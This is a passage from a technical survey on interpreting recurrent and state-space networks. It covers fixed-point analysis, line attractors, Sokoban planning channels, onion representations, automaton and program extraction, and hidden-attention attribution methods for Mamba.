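In the same network, the upper memory disappears once the held input falls below about −0.533. At −0.6, a state that starts at 0.958 still takes 12 steps to cross zero, and it spends five of them between 0.8 and 0.6. The bit flips if the input stops after 12 steps, but if it stops after 11, the unit returns to its old memory. The fixed points at zero input explain why the threshold is zero, but they don't explain the delay, which comes from the slow point at 0.74 that a search at zero input cannot find.

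Trained networks behave similarly. Smith and colleagues point out that in the task where a cue selects motion or colour, the two line attractors never exist at the same time, because each depends on its own context input.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* compares a handcrafted attractor model with a trained network that plans paths. Both settled on the better of two good paths. A strong enough push towards one location on the other path made both switch to representing that entire path. When the push ended, the handcrafted model stayed with the new path, while the trained network returned to the original one. Without the push, the trained network had only one stable fixed point. Someone who observed the two systems only during the push would have concluded that they used the same mechanism.

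A network's fixed points depend on its input, so for laboratory tasks the remedy is to search for them at each input separately, as Driscoll and colleagues did. This works less well for text, where the input changes with every word. A fixed point found at zero input describes only where the state would settle if the text stopped and the input stayed at zero.

### Away from the fixed points

When a network's state is between fixed points, it is often unclear which one to linearise around, and the nearest is not always the best choice. Linearisation errors also build up over successive steps. Smith and colleagues found that a standard linearised network drifted so far from the original that they could only test it one step at a time, resetting it to the true state after each step.

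They therefore trained the linear description together with the network. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has its own state, a_t. At each step a small auxiliary network E looks at that state and chooses a point to linearise around:

e_t = E(a_{t−1})

The system then takes one linear step, using the main network's Jacobians at that point:

a_t = e_t + J(e_t)(a_{t−1} − e_t) + J_inp(e_t)(x_t − x*)

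Here x* is a reference input, either zero or the current context cue. Both systems learn the task, and training adds two penalties. The term |e_t − F(e_t, x*)|² pushes the chosen points towards fixed points of the main network, and |a_t − h_t|² keeps the two states close together. After training, the researcher has a fixed or slow point for every state without a separate search.

On the three-bit memory task, the linear system running by itself for whole 25-step trials stayed closer to its network than the standard method did over single steps. It also did better on the context task, where it added up the relevant evidence along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1. Smith and colleagues also applied a version to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. The system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every moment of every trial, so a single linear system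 was enough.

However, part of the improvement on the memory task came from changing the network. An ordinary GRU trained on this task had the usual stable memories and saddles. With joint training, the memories became only marginally stable, with some eigenvalues very close to 1, and the saddles disappeared. The same happened when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an already trained GRU. On the context task, the solution hardly changed. Joint training is therefore a good way to build a network that is easy to explain, but using it to explain an existing network is risky because it may replace the mechanism under study.

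Some computations do not depend on fixed points. Suppose a chain of 20 units in which each unit passes its value to the next at every step and keeps nothing. A pulse at the first unit takes 20 steps to leave the network, but the only fixed point is at zero and every eigenvalue is 0, so the formula for memory time gives zero.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that networks can learn solutions of this general type. The researchers trained a series of networks on standard neuroscience tasks and penalised each one if its activity was linearly predictable from that of its predecessors. The later networks stored information in activity directions that changed over time, rather than in fixed-point attractors or slow regions. Some outperformed ordinary networks on difficult inputs unlike the training data. A search would still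 find fixed points in such a network, but they would explain little about how it works.

### Line attractors are fragile

A true line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 all along the line, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it will practically never produce a perfect one. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, asked what remains after such a change. Their simplest example has two units that inhibit each other. With an adjustable strength w for the inhibition, it reads

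dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

At w = 1, every non-negative pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store any value of the difference d = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. For other values of w, as long as both units receive positive input,

dd/dt = (w − 1) d

At w = 0.99 the line collapses to a single stable point at d = 0, and the network eventually loses the stored number. At w = 1.01 there is a saddle in the middle and a stable point at each end, so the stored number eventually settles at one of two values. The three cases have very different fixed points, but over 10 units of time the stored value changes by only about 10%, so a task that lasts no longer than that would barely reveal the difference.

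Ságodi and colleagues show that this holds much more generally. If the line is bounded and states return to it quickly, Fenichel's theorem guarantees that a small enough change leaves a nearby curve of the same shape. This curve still attracts states, and they move slowly along it. The same is true of rings and surfaces. After time t, the average memory error is at most t times the highest speed along the curve. That speed also measures how far the network is from having a true attractor.

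They then trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle, with noise added to the hidden state. Every solution they found had a slow structure with the same shape as the stored variable, but the number of fixed points varied between networks. A few networks had no fixed points on the slow structure, and their hidden states kept moving around closed loops. Over the 256 steps used in training, the networks that kept track of a turning direction stayed within the predicted error. On much longer runs, the memory drifted to the nearest stable point, so networks with fewer fixed points made larger errors.

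For this kind of memory, the slow structure and the speed along it are more useful to compare than the number of fixed points. The theorem does not rule out good solutions far from any line or ring. Training with noise may also have favoured solutions near a line or ring, since it rewards networks that return to the slow structure after a disturbance.

### Different networks, different solutions

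An analysis of one trained network may not show how other networks solve the same task, but researchers usually analyse only one and generalise from it. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings gave the same outputs during training but reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports similar variety and recommends repeating an analysis over several training runs to separate stable findings from accidental ones.

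In a 2019 study separate from their work on reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared large populations of networks. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as showing that trained networks can share topological features even when the geometry of their activity varies widely. For example, two networks might both have eight memories linked by saddles but arrange them differently in state space. Whether they have "the same solution" depends on whether a researcher compares their topology or their geometry.

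Huang and colleagues used dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity moves and ignores how it is oriented. The method first expands each network's recorded activity into a higher-dimensional space, usually by stacking several successive time steps. It then fits a matrix that predicts the next step from the current one. Finally, it rotates or reflects one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference:

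d(A_x, A_y) = min_C ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

Here C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, two networks might have states that move around identical circles, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. Comparing the shapes would not distinguish them. Their matrices are rotations by 36 and 18 degrees, which no choice of C makes equal, and the distance between them is about 0.44.

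The researchers trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including the bit-memory and sine-wave tasks described earlier. They compared networks that had reached similar training error, then tested them on trials or delays twice as long as in training. Each row of the table shows how one change affected the similarity between independently trained networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
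|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high-rank or dense weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's initial random representations. The result for larger networks applies when feature learning is held constant. In ordinary training, making a network wider tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike.

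These results give some reason to expect networks to agree more on demanding tasks than on simple ones. They also show that similar dynamics on the training task do not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere, since stronger feature learning made networks more alike in one respect and less alike in the other. Ordinary networks may also agree partly because of how researchers train them. The networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* solved familiar tasks in other ways once a penalty ruled out the usual solution.

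### Seeing only part of the system

Because neuroscientists cannot read the brain's connection weights, they often train a recurrent network to reproduce recorded activity and look for fixed points in that network. The recordings usually cover a tiny fraction of the neurons involved. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this procedure on two simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

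Both circuits added up an input signal over time. One used a line attractor, and the other used a feedforward chain like the one above, with extra connections from every stage to the last. The researchers fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to the activity of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor. In each model, the longest memory time was more than 64 times the next longest, while earlier work had accepted a factor of two as evidence of an approximate line attractor.

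Suppose every unit in the 20-unit chain also sends its value to one output neuron, and the researcher records only that neuron. After a pulse at the first unit, the output neuron stays at 1 for 20 steps and then drops to 0. The least-squares fit of a one-variable linear model to this recording multiplies its state by 19/20 = 0.95 at each step, which gives it a memory time of 19.5 steps, although every eigenvalue of the real network is 0. A model with few variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue.

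When the original circuit had a line attractor, the fitted models recovered it even from 5% of the neurons. A fitted model is therefore expected to have a line attractor if the circuit has one, but it may also have one if the circuit has a chain.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and run its true update, so the problem arises mostly in neuroscience. It can also arise in artificial networks if researchers replace the network with a small model fitted to a few summary dimensions.

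Knowing the circuit's wiring can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested automatically discovered models on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. An unconstrained model largely missed the input that one group of neurons received from another and compensated with recurrent activity absent from the real circuit. A second model received a list of which connections existed between the two groups, without their strengths, and recovered the connections' signs and relative sizes. It also settled correctly after a disturbance, while the unconstrained model produced false oscillations.

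### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can score a method on a simulated circuit because they can compare the method's answer with the circuit's actual mechanism. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark (Versteeg and colleagues, 2025) standardizes this procedure. Researchers first train a network on a task, so that its activity comes from a real computation and they can inspect its fixed points. They then give the method only simulated recordings from that network and compare the dynamics it infers with the network's own.

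*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) followed this protocol with MemoryPro, the task of holding a direction through a delay. Its method uses a shared model to generate separate recurrent weights for each trial. The method accounted for 94% of the variance in the activity, and its fixed points closely resembled the original network's central point and ring. In a separate test with rhythmic inputs, the eigenvalues of the inferred weights reflected the input frequency only when the researchers restricted the weights to low rank.

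Researchers can also make the recordings more realistic. *When predict can also explain* starts from a 64-unit network that remembers two bits, keeps only some of its units and converts their activity into random spikes before fitting any models. A method that succeeds on complete, clean recordings may still fail in the situation that Qian and colleagues studied. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that extremely sparse sampling makes the reconstructed dynamics unreliable even for an idealised observer who already knows the true equations.

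A good score also depends on what the test compares. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) uses the classic equations for a nerve cell's electrical activity to make the point that a model that recovers the cell's hidden states has not necessarily recovered the rules that govern them. Dynamical similarity analysis goes further than comparing states, but it still works from recorded activity, stacking successive time steps. Qian and colleagues found that delay embeddings, which stack time steps in the same way, did not appear to separate their chain from their line attractor.

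Interventions provide information that passive recordings lack. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model fitted to stimulation experiments recovers the hidden state up to a linear map and a shift, even if researchers must discard the channels at the stimulated sites. Such a change of coordinates preserves the number of fixed points and their eigenvalues. In the 20-unit chain, a single push to the output neuron shows that the fitted model is wrong, because the model predicts that 95% of the push will remain one step later, while none of it remains in the real network.

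## Can features and circuits be found in small recurrent networks?

Fixed-point analysis treats the whole hidden state as one moving point. Researchers can also split the state into parts and look for features and circuits, as they do with transformers. The most detailed attempt concerns a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

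### Locating a plan with probes

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move, so it combines recurrence over time with a short loop over depth. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per board square. The layers are convolutional, so they update every square with the same weights, using that square and its neighbours.

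The network learns from rewards alone, without an explicit model of the game. Yet DRC networks solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move, which suggests that they plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan by training linear probes. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They could also predict that either event would never happen.

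The smallest probes had 160 weights and took only the 32 numbers at one square as input. They did far better than the same probes trained on the raw board, and including the neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores its plan for each square at the matching position on its internal grid. The probe outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, showed routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the probes' predictions kept improving over the 15 extra passes through the layers.

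To test whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, 200 to test the player's route and 200 to test a box's route. Each level had a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They repeated the "never" edit at every step. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route.

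| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often on the player's route, and their success varied greatly between sets. The clearest evidence comes from the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

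### Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained DRC and found that they did not need probes because many individual channels already had a clear meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the network plans to push a box right from there.

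They inspected all 96 channels by hand. Of these, 59 represented planned paths, eight represented the next move, eight mostly represented targets, and 21 had no clear meaning. Some path channels covered roughly the next ten moves, and others covered later moves. This separation allows the network to plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. It stores the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done.

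Once the channels have labels, the weights between them can be interpreted too. Suppose a corridor has squares 1 to 7, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The network first activates "box right" near the two ends, say at squares 1 and 6. One set of weights then copies the activation one square to the right, because a box pushed right from square 1 arrives at square 2. Another set copies it one square to the left. After one update, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two the path is complete. Extending the path only from the box end would take four updates.

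Other weights produce turns by copying activation into a channel for a different direction. They are weaker than the weights for going straight, so the network turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same copying weights carry these back along the path, erasing it so that another can replace it. If two routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is active.

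Taufeeque and colleagues tested the backtracking step by making the negative values positive. When a planned path would otherwise have faded, this change kept it active 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels.

If the network keeps whichever path connects first, it should favour short paths only because they usually take fewer updates to complete. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two, it chose the shorter one. The training reward penalised every step, so the network had learned a slightly different goal from the one it was trained on.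 Taufeeque and colleagues therefore present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

The weights also explained a failure on large boards, where the plan faded as it grew longer. The original network solved a family of zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. (The paper's main text credits a factor of 1.4 with solving a 40-by-40 level, but its appendix credits 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

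How much of the network this explains depends on the measure. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for earlier probes. But a linear combination of labelled features predicted the activity of the box channels with an average correlation of only 0.66, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlation as a lower bound, because a linear fit misses gradual changes and rejected plans.

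They also could not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. The main structures did appear in four other networks trained from different random starts. The architecture probably made the analysis easier, since each channel is a map of the board and the same few weights apply at every square. Recurrent networks that read text don't have this spatial layout.

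### Features stored by size

The Sokoban channels fit the common assumption in interpretability research that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on some version of this assumption. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in GRUs, one of the gated networks used in the sentiment studies.

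Each network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more made almost no errors. The state at the end of the input must contain the whole sequence, so the researchers asked how it stores the symbol at each position.

They first assumed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the hidden state. They trained a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped the dimensions for chosen positions between two sequences and checked whether the symbols at those positions were also swapped in the network's output. In a second version, they looked for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols.

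| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap directions for single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap directions for symbol pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by size ("onion") | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both swaps failed on the smallest networks. The method worked on networks of the same size trained without feeding their outputs back in, so the method itself was not at fault. The behavior of the gates may explain the failure. In the largest networks, the gates of different units shut sharply at different positions. In the 64-unit networks, they all closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last, with its direction identifying the symbol and its size identifying the position.

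Suppose the state has two numbers. Symbol A adds (1, 0) and B adds (0, 1), scaled by 1, 0.4 and 0.16 at the three positions, so the sequence ABA gives (1.16, 0.4). To read the sequence, the network picks the symbol with the larger number, A, and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). B now has the larger number, and subtracting it at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), which is A at scale 0.16. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

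The example also shows why a linear probe fails. The two numbers always add up to 1.56, so all the information is in their difference:

| First two symbols | First number minus second |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.24 or 1.56 |
| AB | 0.44 or 0.76 |
| BA | −0.76 or −0.44 |
| BB | −1.56 or −1.24 |

As the difference falls, the second symbol alternates between A and B, so no single threshold separates them. Once the first symbol is gone, a threshold at zero does separate them.

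The successful intervention replaces a symbol at position j by changing the state h to

h' = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old),  s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two symbols, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the scale s_j depends on position. In the small example, changing the second symbol of ABA to A adds 0.4 × (1, −1) and gives (1.56, 0), the vector for AAA. The researchers trained e_old, e_new and the constants g, γ, β and b while keeping the network's weights frozen. When they fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could no longer decay exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%.

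An onion needs only 30 directions, which fit in a small network's 64-dimensional state, while separate directions for every symbol at every position would require about 300. However, the onion edit also worked on large networks that do have separate directions, so its success alone does not show which representation a network uses. The case for onions in small networks also depends on evidence from the gates and the failed swaps.

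Probes gave further support. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence from a 64-unit state at once, but a probe that removed each symbol before decoding the next was almost perfect. A sparse autoencoder might be misleading here because it could describe the state for ABA as 1.16 parts A and 0.4 parts B, which correctly identifies both symbols but leaves their order implicit in the coefficients.

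Onion representations suit a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, because the network cannot reach an inner layer directly. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on this task and left open whether larger models store anything in the same way. This question matters for later attempts to build feature dictionaries for the states of large recurrent models.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

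An older approach tries to replace the whole network with a simpler machine. Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Giles and others in the 1990s, who grouped a network's hidden states and treated each group as one state of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them on each input symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states and switches between them at every 1.

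The early methods divided each unit's range into intervals. Even with two intervals per unit, a network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided this by using L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from queries. L* has the network classify strings, then proposes the smallest automaton consistent with the results. For the even-number example, five strings are enough: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The network classifies 1 differently from the empty string, so the automaton needs a second state, and 11 leads back to the first.

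L* also requires checking whether its proposed automaton matches the network on every possible string, which nobody can do directly. Weiss and colleagues instead compared the proposal with a second, rougher automaton, built by grouping the network's hidden states, starting with a single group. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. They gave the string to L* as a counterexample if the proposal was wrong, and split a group if the grouping was wrong. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

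The method recovered all seven languages in a standard set of small languages, taking under two seconds for each. It exactly recovered 36 of 54 randomly generated languages with a limit of 30 seconds. The older interval method could not extract a complete automaton from comparable networks in 1,000 seconds, and its partial results often had more than 60,000 states.

Automaton extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But it never produced a useful automaton for this network. After about three minutes it had produced one with 134 states and close to chance accuracy on the training strings, and then it ran out of time. A network with irregular errors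 does not behave simply enough for a small automaton to match it.

Even simple behaviour can require a large automaton. An automaton needs eight states to represent a network that remembers three independent bits, and more than a million for one that remembers 20. Recognising balanced brackets requires unlimited states, and each counterexample extended the extracted automaton by just one level of nesting.

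### Turning a network into Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of recurrent networks into Python programs, which can describe many states briefly by using variables. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, looks for bits or integers in the hidden states, and searches for short formulas that connect them.

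To find integers, it looks for regular spacing. If a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. With input bits c and d, the program it extracted computes

output = carry XOR c XOR d,  new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

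This is the usual method of adding column by column. A program can also be checked more rigorously than a network, and the researchers formally verified that this one correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

Simplifying the weights makes the programs MIPS produces easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS normally produced a program that stores the five numbers and sums them. Without the simplification, it produced lines such as next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480.

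MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already excluded tasks that their small networks could not learn perfectly. Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for failure. Noise sometimes put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, which prevented the search from finding a formula. Other networks, such as those that had to find the most frequent number, used continuous quantities that do not divide naturally into integers.

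The search also grows factorially with the number of clusters. To interpret 2ᵇ clusters as b bits, MIPS tries every assignment of clusters to bit strings, which means 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

### How small a network is still too large?

In January 2026, *AlgZoo* showed that full explanation breaks down even in very small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The recurrent networks it studied most closely read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained only if researchers can derive its accuracy from its weights, without just running it on examples.

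For a network with 10 parameters that takes lists of two numbers, they derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that takes lists of three. They only partly understand the next one they studied in depth, which has 16 units and 432 parameters, takes lists of ten, and is right 95.3% of the time.

One part they do understand is a pair of units, a and b, that tracks the largest number so far. With small weights omitted, the pair follows

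a' = max(0, a + b),  b' = max(0, x − a − b)

| Input x | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Unit a holds the largest number before the current input, and unit b holds the amount by which the current input exceeds it. Three more units build on this pair: one computes how far the current input falls below the largest number so far, and the other two do the same but each leave one particular earlier input out of the maximum. The remaining 11 units mostly have dense connections, and the researchers could not identify a clear function for them. The approximations also introduce errors that add up.

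For the smallest network, ARC could check each region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and each additional input to a recurrent network adds a layer. Checking every region soon takes more computation than testing the network on random examples.

Researchers can explain much of how the Sokoban network plans, even though its output module alone has about 800,000 parameters. This is possible mainly because the standard of explanation is less strict. Taufeeque and colleagues identified parts whose removal or editing had the expected effects, but did not try to derive from the weights how often the network would solve a level.

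## How can a state-space layer be read as a form of attention?

Because a state-space layer's update is linear in the state, researchers can compute an exact table of how much each token draws on each earlier one, even though the layer doesn't store such a table. Several attribution methods for Mamba build on this calculation. They give each input token or pixel a score for its part in a particular output.

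### Unrolling the recurrence

In the simplest case the hidden state is a single number:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t,  y_t = c_t h_t

The state starts at zero, so h_1 = b_1 x_1. Substituting this into the next step gives h_2 = a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, and one more step gives h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3. In general:

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} c_t (a_{s+1} ⋯ a_t) b_s x_s

The factor in front of x_s is the weight of token s in the output at token t. When s = t, no gates intervene, so the weight is c_t b_t.

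Suppose that b and c are always 1, a_2 = 0.9 and a_3 = 0.1. The weights are then:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 1 | | |
| Output at token 2 | 0.9 | 1 | |
| Output at token 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |

The gate at token 3 cuts the weights of both earlier tokens to a tenth. Since gates lie between 0 and 1, no later gate can raise those weights again. An attention head could give token 1 almost no weight at token 3 and more weight at token 4.

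In real layers the state has many entries, so b_s and c_t are vectors. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, matched them to the parts of attention: c_t is the query, b_s the key and x_s the value. In Mamba-2, their revised version of Mamba, each head has one gate per token, and the weight is the query-key product c_t · b_s times the gates in between. For a whole text this becomes

Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ) V

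where L holds the products of gates and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The equivalence covers only attention without a softmax, the step that makes each row of ordinary attention weights positive and makes it sum to 1. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) points out that Mamba has a decay in place of this normalisation. The last row of the table above sums to 1.19, and real Mamba weights can be negative.

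Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3.5, can be unrolled in a similar way. Its gates are matrices because each token also erases what the state stores along that token's key, but the unrolled sum still has one number for each pair of tokens.

### Hidden attention matrices

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derived these weights for the original Mamba and used them to explain predictions. Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each channel (each entry of the layer's input vector). Each channel has N state entries with their own decay rates, and each state entry produces its own matrix of weights. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels, while a transformer of similar size has 3 attention heads, so the Mamba layer has 128N times as many matrices, or about 2,000 times as many with the usual N = 16.

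Nobody can inspect that many matrices, but they are not independent. All channels share the projections that produce the queries and keys, and differ only in their decay rates and in the step size that scales each write. Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over channels. To follow information through the whole model, they used attention rollout, a transformer method that adds the identity matrix to each layer's average, to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results together. A second version, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients to make the map specific to one predicted class. Averaging can hide important weights, since a weight of 0.5 in one channel cancels a weight of −0.5 in another even if both matter.

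The researchers tested the maps on ImageNet by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels and measuring the model's accuracy. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall sharply when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first and stay high when the lowest-scoring are masked first. The baseline was the same kind of map for a vision transformer. With the highest-scoring pixels masked first, rollout gave an average accuracy of 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for the transformer, which favours Mamba. With the lowest-scoring masked first, it gave 41.9% and 43.5%, which favours the transformer. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the maps.

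### The convolution and the output gate

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few preceding tokens, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result. After the recurrence, the block multiplies the output by a gate computed separately from the block's input. The first hidden attention matrices left out the convolution, SiLU and the gate.

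Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the missing parts. The convolution is already a matrix. SiLU(x) equals x times sigmoid(x), so for a given input it amounts to multiplying by a known number, and so does the gate. Multiplying everything together gives one matrix for the whole block, and the same approach works for Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin. Because this comparison uses the same vision Mamba throughout, it is more informative than the one with a transformer:

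| Mamba-Attribution on ImageNet | Recurrence only | Whole block |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, highest-scoring pixels masked first (lower is better) | 16.6% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy, lowest-scoring pixels masked first (higher is better) | 39.6% | 51.3% |
| Overlap with the true outline of the object | 54.2% | 62.5% |

Leaving the convolution out of the new matrix lowered the overlap to 50.6%, and leaving out the gate lowered it to 55.8%. Leaving out SiLU made almost no difference.

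The gate may matter even more than these figures suggest. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) ran a video version of Mamba on one clip while replacing some of its internal values with those from another clip. When they replaced only the output gates, the model predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they replaced everything that sets the weights of the recurrence but left the gates alone, it did so in at most 2%. They tested 40 pairs per dataset and do not claim that the result holds for other Mamba models. The recurrence still matters, because the gates in later blocks depend on what earlier recurrences have gathered. But a map of recurrence weights alone omits a part of the block that can determine the prediction.

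### Measuring contributions token by token

A weight is not yet a contribution. In the three-token example, token 1 has a weight of only 0.09 at the end, but if x_1 is 20 and the other inputs are 1, it supplies 1.8 of an output of 2.9. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, therefore split the block's output vector at each position into one vector per earlier token:

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} T_t(x_s)

Each vector T_t(x_s) includes the effects of the convolution, the recurrence, the output gate and the final projection. The simplest score for how much token s contributes is the vector's length. A variant called ALTI scores how much closer the vector brings the sum to the full output, and another, ALTI-Logit, adds up contributions to the predicted word over all layers.

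SiLU prevents an exact split between tokens because it acts after the convolution has already mixed several of them. SiLU(2) is 1.76, but if two tokens contributed 1 each, applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error because the alternatives they tried did worse. They also removed SiLU from a Mamba-2 model, which makes the split exact, and trained the model further. Its translations scored 83.3 on a standard quality measure, compared with 83.4 for the original.

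For a test with a known answer, they trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should link each copied token to its original or an immediate neighbour. They compared methods by average precision, which is 1 when all the correct links rank above all the others:

| | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
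| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |

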